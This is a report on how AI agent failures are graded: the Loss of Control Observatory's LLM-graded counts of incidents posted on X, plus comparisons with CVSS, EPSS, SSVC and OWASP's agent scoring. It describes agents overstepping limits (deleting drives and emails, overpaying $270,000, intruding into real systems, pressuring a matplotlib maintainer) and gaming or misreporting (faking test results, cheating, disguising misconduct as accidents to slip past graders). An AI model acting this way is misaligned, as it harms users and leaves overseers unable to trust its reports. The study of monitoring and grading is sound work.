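Developers don't have to report most failures, but their customers often post them online. The Loss of Control Observatory collects such posts from the social network X and uses a language model to grade them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the observatory with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The observatory counts failures that did little or no harm, so its records show what happens to grades when there are many such cases.

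### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and its results for October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. The count includes scheming, which is misaligned and covert, and "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only misaligned or only covert, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction.

The researchers searched for posts that mentioned an AI system, used a word suggesting misconduct or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts and was told to keep any doubtful ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the remaining posts and their screenshots and scored each post from 0 to 9. The researchers kept the posts that scored at least 5 and grouped those about the same event.

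| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts kept after screening | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Distinct incidents | 698 |

Grouping the posts changed the count a lot. One story, about an agent that deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal AI agents.

Some duplicates remained. The researchers checked five posts about Replit by hand and counted them as five incidents. According to their descriptions, two were about the database deletion of July 2025, two were about a codebase that an agent wiped later, and one was a round-up of several companies' failures. The July deletion happened three months before the study period began. Errors of this size barely change a total of 698, but they show how a famous failure can be counted again when people keep posting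 about it.

The score mainly measures how strong the evidence is that the behaviour was real and not an ordinary error. The seriousness of the behaviour matters mostly at the upper end. A score of 5 means that scheming-related behaviour is the more likely explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. Nearly three quarters were at the threshold, so scoring every incident one point lower would have left only 182.

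In the incident that scored 8, another OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. After the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected the change, the agent published a blog post that accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which did not explicitly ask for such behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues were concerned because the agent took several steps towards its goal and tried to pressure a person into giving up control of important software.

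The most damaging incidents were often weaker evidence of scheming. An agent managing a cryptocurrency treasury sent a stranger about $270,000 in tokens after a request for a far smaller sum. Another agent wiped an entire drive, including years of photographs, after its user asked it to clear a cache. Both incidents could easily have come from poor judgement or a misread instruction.

### How the grader inflated scores

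Early versions of the AI grader gave scores that were too high, so the researchers rewrote its prompt. They told the model to choose the lower score when unsure between two, and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. Before giving a 7 or more, it had to consider whether a sceptical safety researcher would find the incident noteworthy from the post alone. They also told it to ignore the user's tone, since a user's alarm does not make the behaviour any worse. Mylius had encountered a similar problem with the MIT tracker.

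To check the new prompt, two experts scored 52 posts, and the researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. The kappa between the two experts was 0.70. Of nine models, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts' consensus, with a kappa of 0.77.

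This does not quite mean that the model graded better than a person. The consensus was usually the average of two people's scores, which varies less than either person's scores and so is easier to agree with. The researchers also chose the best of nine models using the same 52 posts they used to report its result.

The more serious limitation is that the 52 posts included hand-picked examples of each kind of behaviour, while only about one in 205 of the screened posts scored 5 or more. With so many irrelevant posts, a grader that wrongly passed just one in 400 would add about 460 false reports, or half of the 895. A test on 52 posts can't detect an error that rare.

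### A fivefold rise

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening grew by a factor of only 1.7, so more talk about misbehaving AI doesn't fully explain the rise. The difference was far too large to be due to chance.

The increase still doesn't show that models became more inclined to misbehave. Several products for running agents came out during those months, including OpenClaw in November. If people used agents five times as much and the agents misbehaved at the same rate, the count would also rise about fivefold. Users may also have started posting better evidence. To separate these explanations, we would need to know how many times agents could have misbehaved and did not, which only the companies could work out. A forward-looking grader needs the rate of misbehavior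 for a model and its successor, and the Observatory can't supply it.

The near doubling of incidents from June to July that news outlets reported in August was a return to the earlier level after a quiet June. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives the figures as 158 in June and 306 in July. July's total comes to 9.9 a day, almost the same as the 10.0 a day in the last month of the original study. The rate then reached a new high of 11.3 a day in the 30 days to August 7, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on July 21, and the disclosure may have prompted more people to post about their own agents.

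According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), most of the year's incidents came from software developers who used AI at work. The sample therefore provides little evidence about agents in hospitals or schools, where staff may be unable to publish a screenshot or may not recognise what went wrong. Most incidents did no significant harm, though the Observatory put a growing share in its higher grades because of the deception or misalignment involved. In one recent case, a gym member's agent removed someone else from the waiting list for a morning class to get its user a place.

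Relying on one social network probably makes the Observatory's count too low as well as skewed, but it still finds many failures that are missing from other records. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July, while the Observatory recorded 464 in June and July alone.

An automated monitor then logged news coverage of the July total as another incident. The entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), summarizes about 300 cases, but its label suggests new harm. The monitor's AI-written explanation for the label cites "multiple realized harms".

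### Nine real alarms in 108

AI companies have far more cases to sort than the Observatory does. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in September. Saillofest (2026), in *Les incidents impliquant des IA se comptent en dizaines de milliers*, adds that the true scale is unknown. At 15 minutes each, 30,000 episodes would take one person 7,500 hours, or about four years of work. Companies therefore need a quick way to decide which failures deserve a closer look.

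Even a good grader will mostly raise false alarms if dangerous flaws are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 failures come from a dangerous disposition. A grader that catches 90% of them will flag nine. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 990, it will raise 99 false alarms, and only nine of its 108 alarms, or one in 12, will be real.

| Dangerous cases caught | Other cases wrongly flagged | Alarms | Real alarms | Dangerous cases missed |
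|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 108 | 9 | 1 |
| 100% | 10% | 109 | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 1% | about 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 50% | 1% | about 15 | 5 | 5 |

Catching every dangerous case hardly improves the share of alarms that are real. Cutting the rate of wrong flags from 10% to 1% raises that share to nearly half. But a grader that becomes stricter about what it flags will usually miss more dangerous cases too, as in the last row.

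An alarm from the original grader raises the chance of a dangerous disposition from 1% to about 8%, which is a good reason to run another test but not to give the failure a top grade. If a second check had the same error rates but erred independently, it would reduce the 108 alarms to about 18, of which eight would be real. But two language models reading the same screenshot are unlikely to err independently, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that no pair of models did better than Claude Opus 4.6 alone. Trying to reproduce the failure under varied conditions is more useful because it provides new evidence.

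Nobody knows the real proportion of dangerous dispositions. If it were 10% instead of 1%, half of the original grader's alarms would be real. So people who disagree about whether an alarm system is worth having may agree on the grader's accuracy and differ only about how common the danger is.

### What false alarms do to people

Nurses in intensive care face similar odds. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* gives a figure of about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult units, or one every 105 seconds. More than 80% need no clinical action. According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, some nurses ignore alarms or switch them off when they shouldn't, and US regulators have attributed deaths to alarm fatigue. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites 566 alarm-related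 deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration. That total does not show how many patients would have lived with fewer alarms.

Estimates of how many hospital alarms are false vary widely. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study that found 70.8% of alarms valid and 15.3% false, and another in which only 16.9% had been properly triggered. Part of the difference may come from definitions. A patient's oxygen level can drop and then recover within seconds, so the alarm is accurate but the nurse has nothing to do. Many AI failures are like this. A report that an agent lied about running a test may be true and still require no urgent response, and giving it a high grade would add to alarm fatigue even though nobody made a mistake.

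Research on tornadoes gives some evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004, allowing for other differences between the tornadoes. They estimated that deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. They also estimated that a fall in the national share of false warnings over the period had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

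False alarms and the length of advance warning had effects of about the same size. Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not save lives simply by issuing more warnings and accepting more false alarms, or by issuing fewer to avoid them. Similarly, lowering the bar for grading an AI failure as serious may gain nothing, even if it catches more of the dangerous flaws. But the study inferred from the casualties that people had stopped responding, without observing what they did.

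Surveys of how people respond to warnings have produced mixed results. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found that the actual share of false warnings in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter or other protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. Respondents reported their own behaviour, however, and false warnings were so common nearly everywhere, at about 87% on average, that there were few counties with reliable warnings to compare. Lim and colleagues also cite an earlier survey by Trainor and colleagues in which the actual share did predict protective action.

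People who sort AI incidents are more like the nurses than the residents, because they routinely handle many alarms. A resident knows within an hour whether a tornado came, but a forward-looking grade may concern a system that a company releases next year. Unlike the nurses or residents, responders therefore can't quickly learn which graders to trust, so they may start ignoring a good one or keep believing a bad one.

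Missed dangers also damage trust. One study that Lim and colleagues review found that both missed tornadoes and false alarms made people less willing to trust the US weather service and respond to its warnings. An organisation that reacts to alarm fatigue by lowering all its grades could therefore still lose its audience's trust.

### How grades drift down

Familiarity can deflate grades, because people stop treating expected behaviour as a warning. This may be why OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue after the alert of June 2026. The Observatory faces a version of this problem because, in addition to its main score, it gives each post a novelty score from 0 to 4, with 0 for behaviour that AI safety researchers already discuss widely. The novelty score helps to find new problems, but sorting incidents by it would put the best-established flaws last. The thousandth agent to fake its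 test results is no less dangerous than the first, and repeated cases are better evidence of a disposition than a single one.

Companies also have a commercial reason to grade their own failures low, or not to look for them, and a company that doesn't look is in effect giving every unexamined run the lowest grade. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's disclosure in July, developers quickly identified similar, previously unknown incidents at other firms.

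Commercial interest can also push grades up. Some researchers suspected that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for publicity. Shaffer Shane and colleagues recommend more investment in the kind of monitoring they do, and a rising count of incidents helps support that recommendation. This doesn't justify dismissing their figures, but it is a reason for someone else to check a sample of the grades.

Calling a failure a misconfiguration also tends to lower its grade, since a wrong setting is usually easy to correct. The description is often accurate but incomplete. For example, when Claude models broke into three organisations' systems, the setup mistake did not explain why some of the models continued after finding evidence that the systems were real.

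Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies locked things down quickly after the summer's incidents, while their ability to detect loss of control lagged behind. Locking down a test environment is worth doing because it makes the same behaviour less harmful, but it can also hide the behaviour if nobody records failed attempts. A company could find out whether the setting was the whole problem by correcting it, running the task again and counting failed attempts as well as successes.

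The Observatory's instruction to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors carries a similar risk. It was a reasonable response to grade inflation, but it guards only against grading too severely, not too leniently. If capable agents learn to make their misconduct look like an accident, a grader following this instruction will miss the cases that matter most.

### Remedies

Grading each failure once for present harm and separately for what it suggests about future systems would remove one motive for grade inflation, because nobody would need to exaggerate the damage from a blog post to draw attention to the agent that wrote it. The Observatory already scores harm separately, from 0 to 6. With two grades, the $270,000 transfer could rank high for harm and low for scheming, and the matplotlib case the reverse.

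The Observatory's main score still combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour. A 5 can mean a serious act supported by a partial screenshot, or a well-documented act that hardly matters. An investigator should look for more evidence in the serious case and can leave the minor one alone, so a separate confidence rating would help. Each grade also needs to measure something different, as Apollo Research's axes of severity and persistence are meant to.

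Unlike separate grades, a quota for top grades reduces the number of alarms. If the Observatory had set a quota of 30 top grades for its first five months, it could have kept exactly the incidents that scored 7 or more. But a quota's usefulness depends on how well the incidents are ranked. Picking 20 of the 108 alarms at random would, on average, include fewer than two of the nine real ones.

A fixed quota also makes a grade depend on what else happened that month. The same failure might get a top grade in a quiet month but not in a busy one, and the number of top grades would no longer show whether things were getting worse. The instruction in the Observatory's prompt that a 9 should be extremely rare is a mild form of quota. No incident received a 9. Perhaps none deserved it, but the instruction may also have made the model less likely to give one. It would be better to limit the number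 of full investigations and leave the grades unrestricted.

Expiry dates suit forward-looking grades because these grades contain a prediction. A company could let a grade lapse when it releases its next model, unless repeating the original test shows that the flaw is still there. This would keep old alarms from piling up and gradually build a record of which predictions came true. But grades could also expire because nobody had paid for the test. A grade should therefore lapse only after a test that could have found the flaw, which for a rare flaw means more than a few hundred clean runs.

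Graders can drift even when the written scale stays the same. If the Observatory replaces Claude Opus 4.6 with a newer model, the scores may shift and create a false trend. Scoring the same 52 posts with each new model would reveal a large shift. Detecting a small change in the false-alarm rate would take a larger set with many more ordinary posts.

Deflation is harder to detect because people seldom look again at a failure with a low grade. Checking a random sample would help, but it could easily miss the dangerous failures. The strictest grader in the table leaves 985 failures unflagged, five of them dangerous, and a random sample of 100 has only about a 40% chance of including at least one of the five. If the grader had dismissed 200 of the failures as misconfigurations or ordinary errors, and all five dangerous ones were among them, a random sample of 100 from that group would have about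 a 97% chance of including at least one.

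## Software vulnerability scoring as a precedent

For more than twenty years, computer security teams have graded flaws by the harm they could do. A software *vulnerability* is a defect that an attacker could use to steal data, change it or take over a machine. Researchers often find one before any attacker has used it. A scale that graded only present harm would give such a vulnerability the lowest grade, however dangerous it was.

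Security teams need grades because they cannot fix everything. Each publicly known vulnerability gets an ID number in a list called CVE. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the list had gained more than 100,000 entries in 2026 by mid-November. The total for 2023 was 29,065, according to Wixey's *Prioritizing patching*. Wixey also cites research in which the median organisation could fix about 15% of its open vulnerabilities in a month.

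### How a vulnerability gets its score

Most teams start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a score from 0 to 10. A US government advisory council commissioned it in 2003, and FIRST, an international association of security response teams, has run it since 2005. Version 3.1, from 2019, uses a formula. The scorer answers eight questions, and each answer except the one about scope has a fixed weight. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, list them:

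| Question | Answers and weights |
|---|---|
| From where can an attacker reach the flaw? | Any network 0.85, nearby network 0.62, local access 0.55, physical contact 0.2 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| What privileges does the attacker need first? | None 0.85, user 0.62, administrator 0.27 |
| Does a user have to do something? | No 0.85, yes 0.62 |
| Can the damage cross a security boundary (scope)? | No weight, but "yes" changes the formula and the weights for privileges |
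| How much confidentiality, integrity and availability is lost (three questions)? | Total loss 0.56, some 0.22, none 0 |

NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, sets out the arithmetic. If the damage stays within one security boundary, the score has two parts:

*impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]*

*exploitability = 8.22 × reach × complexity × privileges × user action*

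The scorer adds the two, caps the sum at 10 and rounds up to one decimal place. The score is zero if the impact is zero.

A flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet without preparation, an account or a careless user, and that gives complete control of the machine, has an impact of 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87 and an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to a score of 9.8. If the attacker needs local access instead, 0.55 replaces the first 0.85, exploitability drops to 2.52 and the score is 8.4. If the attacker needs physical access, the score is 6.8. Scores from 9.0 count as Critical, from 7.0 as High and from 4.0 as Medium, so the same defect can get any of these three labels depending on the access an attacker needs.

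The weights look arbitrary, and FIRST has never explained them, but Mell and colleagues describe how they were derived. Members of FIRST's CVSS group sorted a set of real vulnerabilities into five levels of severity, and hired mathematicians then looked for an equation that would reproduce the sorting. To test the result, Mell and colleagues had 12 of the group's experts compare 66 kinds of vulnerability, which cover 90% of those in the national database. The official scores differed from the nearest set of scores that fully agreed with the experts by 0.13 points on average and by at most 0.40.

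The equation therefore reproduces its maintainers' opinions well, but the test did not measure whether those opinions predict damage. The Loss of Control Observatory's AI grader has the same limitation, because the researchers compared it only with two experts.

A CVSS score is also close to a pure worst-case grade. Wixey notes that the scorer assumes an attacker has already found the flaw, has a working exploit (a method or program for using the flaw) and causes the reasonable worst case. This amounts to setting the chances in the formula for expected future harm to 1 and reporting only the size of the harm. FIRST has become clearer about this over the years. By Wixey's count, the version 2 specification uses "risk" 21 times and "severity" three times, while version 4.0 uses "risk" three times and "severity" 41 times.

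Users can adjust the score. FIRST treats the eight answers as a *base* that stays constant over time and for every user, and provides optional questions about current attacks and the user's own systems. For example, a company that has put a password in front of a vulnerable program can lower its own score. But public databases mostly show only the base score, and many people treat it as final.

### What version 4.0 changed

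FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023 and dropped the formula. It grouped about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 sets, which experts ranked by severity, and scorers now look up the result in a table (FIRST, 2023). Version 4.0 adds a question about whether an attack works only under certain conditions. The question about user action now distinguishes attacks that require the user to do something unusual from those that require only normal use of the program. Scorers also rate damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems. This separation would suit an AI agent, which can do most of its damage through its connected tools.

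The optional question about current attacks has three possible answers: attackers are using the flaw, somebody has demonstrated an exploit, or nobody has reported one. If the scorer leaves it blank, the calculation uses the most severe answer, so missing information raises the grade.

*Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* also lists what FIRST removed, including a rating of the scorer's confidence in the original report. The Observatory could use such a rating, but according to Wixey, databases rarely showed the group of ratings it belonged to, even when it was available. If an AI incident scale made this rating optional, it might be left blank just as often.

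### Too many high scores

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) studied 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed from April to July 2024. More than half had CVSS scores of 7 or higher. When the researchers looked for the 20 most severe by score, 198 tied for a place on the list.

Only 2% to 5% of vulnerabilities are ever known to be exploited, according to Wixey (2024). Suppose that half of 2026's first 100,000 vulnerabilities are rated High or Critical, and that attackers eventually exploit 2,000 to 5,000 of the 100,000. Even if every exploited vulnerability were in the top half, at least 90% of the High or Critical scores would belong to vulnerabilities that nobody exploited. Microsoft's products may not be typical, but the share rated High or Critical would have to be much smaller than half to change this conclusion.

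High scores also miss many dangerous vulnerabilities. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. According to 0dayNews' *Vulnerability Guides*, it had 1,812 entries in early December 2026, and 64% of them scored below 9.0, the threshold for Critical. A team that fixed only Critical flaws would have left about 1,160 of these vulnerabilities open.

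Researchers disagree about how well CVSS scores predict exploitation. Wixey cites a 2014 University of Trento study, which concluded that fixing a vulnerability because of its high score was no better than choosing at random. He also cites a 2023 analysis of more than 28,000 vulnerabilities, in which those scoring 7 were the most likely to attract exploits and those scoring 10 were less likely to than those scoring 8 or 9. Koscinski and colleagues, however, found that CVSS tended to give higher scores to flaws that attackers later exploited. Attackers choose targets for reasons that the formula doesn't include, such as how many people use the product.

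### Scorers who disagree

Two people with the same facts should arrive at roughly the same score. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Zscaler, Inc. as of 10/11/2025* (NVD, 2025) compares scores from NVD, a vulnerability database, with those from Zscaler, a security company, for flaws in Zscaler's products. For one flaw, they gave the same answer to only three of the eight scoring questions. Zscaler considered the attack harder but the losses greater. If both recorded no loss of availability, the formula gives a score of 8.2 for Zscaler's answers and 6.1 for NVD's. Some of their differences offset each other, so the gap between the scores understates how much they disagreed.

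The best-known critic of CVSS is Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a free data transfer tool with more than twenty billion installations. In *CVSS is dead to us*, Stenberg (2025) describes a flaw that his team rated Low because it required unusual circumstances. The team doesn't publish CVSS scores, so CISA assigned the flaw a 9.1, which is Critical. Stenberg asked CISA to lower the score to 5.3 or lower, since he had managed to get 5.3 from the calculator. Within 90 minutes, CISA changed it to 3.4 without giving a reason. In an earlier case, the national database gave a 9.8 to another flaw that curl considered Low, then lowered it to 7.5 after Stenberg complained.

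CISA's staff score flaws in thousands of products they do not know well. According to heise online's *Vulnerability assessment*, the agency took over most of this work after the national database fell far behind. A wrong score spreads quickly because many companies run scanners that raise an alert for any program scoring above some threshold. Stenberg has heard of contracts that require a response within a fixed number of days. He also says that people have deleted parts of their operating system to silence the alerts.

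Stenberg's deeper objection is that no single number can fit every use of a program like curl. In a reply to the post, a member of FIRST's CVSS group agreed that one score for all platforms is difficult, but said that analysts also sometimes make mistakes. Other readers argued that the base score is only a starting point for users to adjust. They are right about the specification, but a small company with a scanner and no security staff is unlikely to adjust it.

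Maintainers also have limited time. In *curl summer of bliss*, the curl project announced that it would handle no vulnerability reports during July 2026. Even someone who found a serious flaw that month had to wait, however good the grading system was.

### Estimating the chance and choosing the action

Security researchers have tried to fix CVSS in two ways. One is to add the probability of exploitation, which CVSS leaves out. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model updates the estimate daily from information such as the product's vendor, the age of the flaw, mentions online and whether exploit code is public. EPSS does not measure how much damage an attack would do.

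Koscinski and colleagues were critical of EPSS, finding that fewer than 20% of the flaws that later entered CISA's catalog had scored above 50% beforehand. This test is harsh because, if only a few in a hundred vulnerabilities are ever exploited, even an excellent forecaster should seldom give one a 50% chance of exploitation within a month. A fairer test would check whether attackers exploit about 2% of the flaws with a score of 2%. Still, a team that waited for a high score before acting would have been too late in most cases.

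*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) also points out that a low monthly chance can add up. If a flaw has a 2% chance of exploitation in every 30-day period, the chance is about 22% over a year and 52% over three years. A forward-looking grade for an AI failure similarly needs a stated period, because a flaw that is unlikely to cause serious harm in the next model may be likely to cause it at some point over the next five.

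The other repair replaces the number with a decision. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to the next. CISA's version has four:

1. Has anyone exploited the flaw, or shown publicly how to?
2. Can an attacker automate the early steps of an attack?
3. Would the attacker get partial or total control of the software?
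4. How much would an attack harm the organisation's work and the public?

The outcome is one of four instructions. *Track* means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and *Track\** means the same with closer monitoring. *Attend* means involving supervisors and fixing it sooner. *Act* means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

A hospital and a hobby website can use the same tree and get different instructions for the same flaw, which partly answers Stenberg's complaint. SSVC can also be selective. It put only eight of the 600 Microsoft flaws in its most urgent group when Koscinski and colleagues assumed that an attack would do medium harm to the organisation and the public. The drawback is that someone at each organisation has to answer the fourth question.

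CISA's catalog of exploited flaws complements both methods. CISA adds a flaw only when there is evidence of real attacks, so the catalog records harm that has already begun. CrowdSec's *How to Prioritise CVEs by Real Exploitation, Beyond CVSS* (2026) reports that a CISA directive now gives US federal agencies 72 hours to fix the highest-risk exploited flaws in internet-facing systems.

These methods seldom agree. Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a fourth system, and found that agreement between every pair was no better than chance (kappa between −0.01 and 0.03). Part of this disagreement is an artefact of sorting very different scales into equal bands, which puts nearly all EPSS scores in the lowest one. More importantly, *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* points out that such disagreement need not be an error, because the systems measure different things. But it also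 found that versions 2 and 3 of CVSS, which are supposed to measure the same thing, often gave the same flaw different severities. A new edition of a scale can therefore change a flaw's grade even when the flaw has not changed.

### Old flaws and better attackers

Software security has a close parallel to grading an AI failure by what a successor would do. A defect can sit harmlessly in a program for ten years because nobody has the skill or patience to exploit it, then become dangerous as attackers improve, even though the code has not changed.

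In 2026, AI made many known software flaws easier to exploit. According to Dataminr's *How to Prioritize Vulnerabilities When AI Writes Exploits in Hours* (2026), AI can now build exploits for known vulnerabilities within hours. Dataminr sells security services and benefits from urgency, but the break-in at Hugging Face that summer had already shown that AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in live systems by themselves. Companies that had put off fixing old flaws because they were hard to attack could no longer rely on that difficulty.

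Suppose an AI model learns to exploit such a flaw, and its grade was correct the day before. The grading systems respond differently:

| System | Effect on the grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | None | The scorer had already assumed a working exploit |
| CVSS 4.0 with the question on current attacks | Can rise | The answer changes from "unreported" to "demonstrated" or "attacked" |
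| EPSS | Probably rises | The model uses new exploit code and online discussion |
| SSVC | Can rise | The answers about exploitation and automation may change |
| CISA's catalog | None until a real attack | Entry requires evidence of exploitation |

The base score already measures the worst case, so it never needs raising as attackers improve, but it also doesn't rise to warn people when the danger increases. Grading every AI failure by its worst case would have the same problem, because the grades would be the same whether a dangerous successor was ten years away or due next month.

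A grade that depends on current conditions can also fall. Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, has a CVSS score of 10. In October 2026 CrowdSec gave it 3 on its own ten-point scale, because most of those still scanning for it were probably researchers or latecomers. CrowdSec sells this kind of live data, but its example is fair. A forward-looking grade for an AI flaw should also be able to fall, such as when companies remove the permissions that made the flaw dangerous.

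### Where the analogy holds and fails

People who grade software vulnerabilities and people who grade AI failures both have to rank flaws that have done little or no harm, and in both fields the grade depends heavily on access. Moving the example flaw from the internet to local access lowered its score from 9.8 to 8.4, and a sandbox similarly reduces the severity of a coding agent's habit of deleting files. The history of CVSS also supports critics who fear grade inflation. Trained professionals using a detailed specification still rated more than half of a large sample High or Critical, largely because they followed its instruction to assume the worst.

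The analogy is weaker for the flaw itself. A software vulnerability is a fixed defect that usually works in every copy of the program under the same conditions. CVSS 4.0 even defines a low-complexity attack as one in which the attacker can expect "repeatable success". An AI flaw usually appears in only a fraction of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs in Gray Swan's tests, and adding a sentence to the prompt can change such a rate severalfold. Analysts who dispute a software flaw can run the exploit, but for an AI flaw they may need thousands of runs and could still disagree about which prompt was fair.

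Software maintainers can also read their code and list the versions that contain a defect, but nobody can read models' weights to list the models that share a flaw. A software flaw persists until somebody changes the code, so a CVSS scorer can assume that the chance of persistence, the first probability in the formula for future harm, is about 1. For AI, that probability is often the main point in dispute, and twenty years of vulnerability scoring give almost no guidance on estimating it.

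Another difference is that in software, the attacker becomes more capable while the flawed program stays the same. In AI, the flawed system itself becomes more capable, and the training that does this may remove the flaw or make it worse. For example, the traffic models that stopped on the ramp got worse as they grew, while cheating by OpenAI's models appears to have fallen sharply between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2.

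The most practical difference is the lack of outcome data for AI failures. EPSS is possible because there are hundreds of thousands of known vulnerabilities, and FIRST learns within a month whether each forecast was right. No comparable record links an AI model's small failures to what later models did. Developers could start one by retesting each new model for every flaw on a shared list. Testing 20 new models a year for 50 flaws would take 1,000 checks, enough to learn roughly which kinds of flaw persist. These checks would not show how often a persistent flaw leads to serious harm, because such harm is still too rare.

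### OWASP's scores for AI agents

OWASP, a software security non-profit, is trying to extend CVSS to AI agents. Huang (2026) announced the current version in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The scoring system is based on the idea that an agent can make an ordinary security flaw worse. For example, a flaw that exposes a database is bad in a program that prints reports, but much worse in an agent that can read the data and email it to a competitor.

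The assessor begins with a CVSS 4.0 score and then rates the agent on ten factors, including its freedom to act without approval, the power of its tools, its memory, its unpredictability and its ability to modify itself. Each factor gets 0, 0.5 or 1, so the total is between 0 and 10. OWASP combines them as follows:

*uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier*

*final score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor*

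The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an exploit and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw's CVSS score is 2.1, and the factors total 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which raises the score to 7.1 and the rating from Low to High.

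That jump depends partly on defaults. An assessor with no information about exploits uses 0.97, and one with no proof of good safeguards uses 1. OWASP justifies the first by arguing that offensive AI can quickly turn a demonstration, or even a description, into a working attack. This builds attackers' progress into the score, but it also means most flaws start near the maximum. If the assessor knew that no exploit existed, the score in this example would be 4.7. With strong safeguards as well, it would be 3.1, which is Low again.

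All ten of OWASP's worked examples end up High or Critical:

| Severity | By CVSS alone | After OWASP's uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 7 |
| High | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 |

The CVSS scores ranged from 2.1 to 9.4, but the final scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0. CVSS already produced too many high scores, and this method adds more. Ordinary flaws might score lower, because OWASP chose the examples to illustrate its ten core risks. Still, the final scores would be less useful than the CVSS scores to someone deciding which of the ten flaws to fix first, and OWASP advises against ranking flaws by small differences within a band.

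Some of the uplift also counts the same thing twice. In the missing-logs example, the flaw is that nobody can trace what the agent did, and the assessor then adds the full point for opacity, which helps raise the score from 5.3 to 8.3. Unpredictability always raises the score, although a flaw that appears in one run out of a hundred could be less dangerous than one that appears every time. The factors have equal weight, so taking instructions in ordinary language counts as much as acting without approval. OWASP calls the limit on the mitigation factor provisional and plans to adjust it using evidence from real deployments.

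The method could still help forward-looking graders because it separates the flaw from the agent around it. Suppose a flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1 in an agent whose factors total 2. With the usual defaults, its final score is 3.6. If a successor had the same flaw and a factor total of 8, the score would be 8.2. The grader can see which permissions and abilities account for the difference, and someone who disagrees can challenge each one. OWASP sensibly concludes that when most of the score comes from the uplift, restricting the agent will help more than repairing the flaw.

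The calculation assumes that the successor has the flaw. It also needs a starting CVSS score, and CVSS is for defects that an attacker can exploit. Nobody attacked the coding agent that deleted a developer's tests, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were themselves the attackers. OWASP's method covers what outsiders can do to an agent much better than what the agent might do by itself.

OWASP is also working on an SSVC-style decision tree for AI agents, which may be more useful. A tree for AI failures could use questions people can answer now, such as whether the failure recurs when someone repeats the situation, whether the agent can reach live systems and whether a person would notice in time. The outcome could be an instruction to test the next model for the same flaw, without estimating how likely that model is to have it.

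## One incident, several grades

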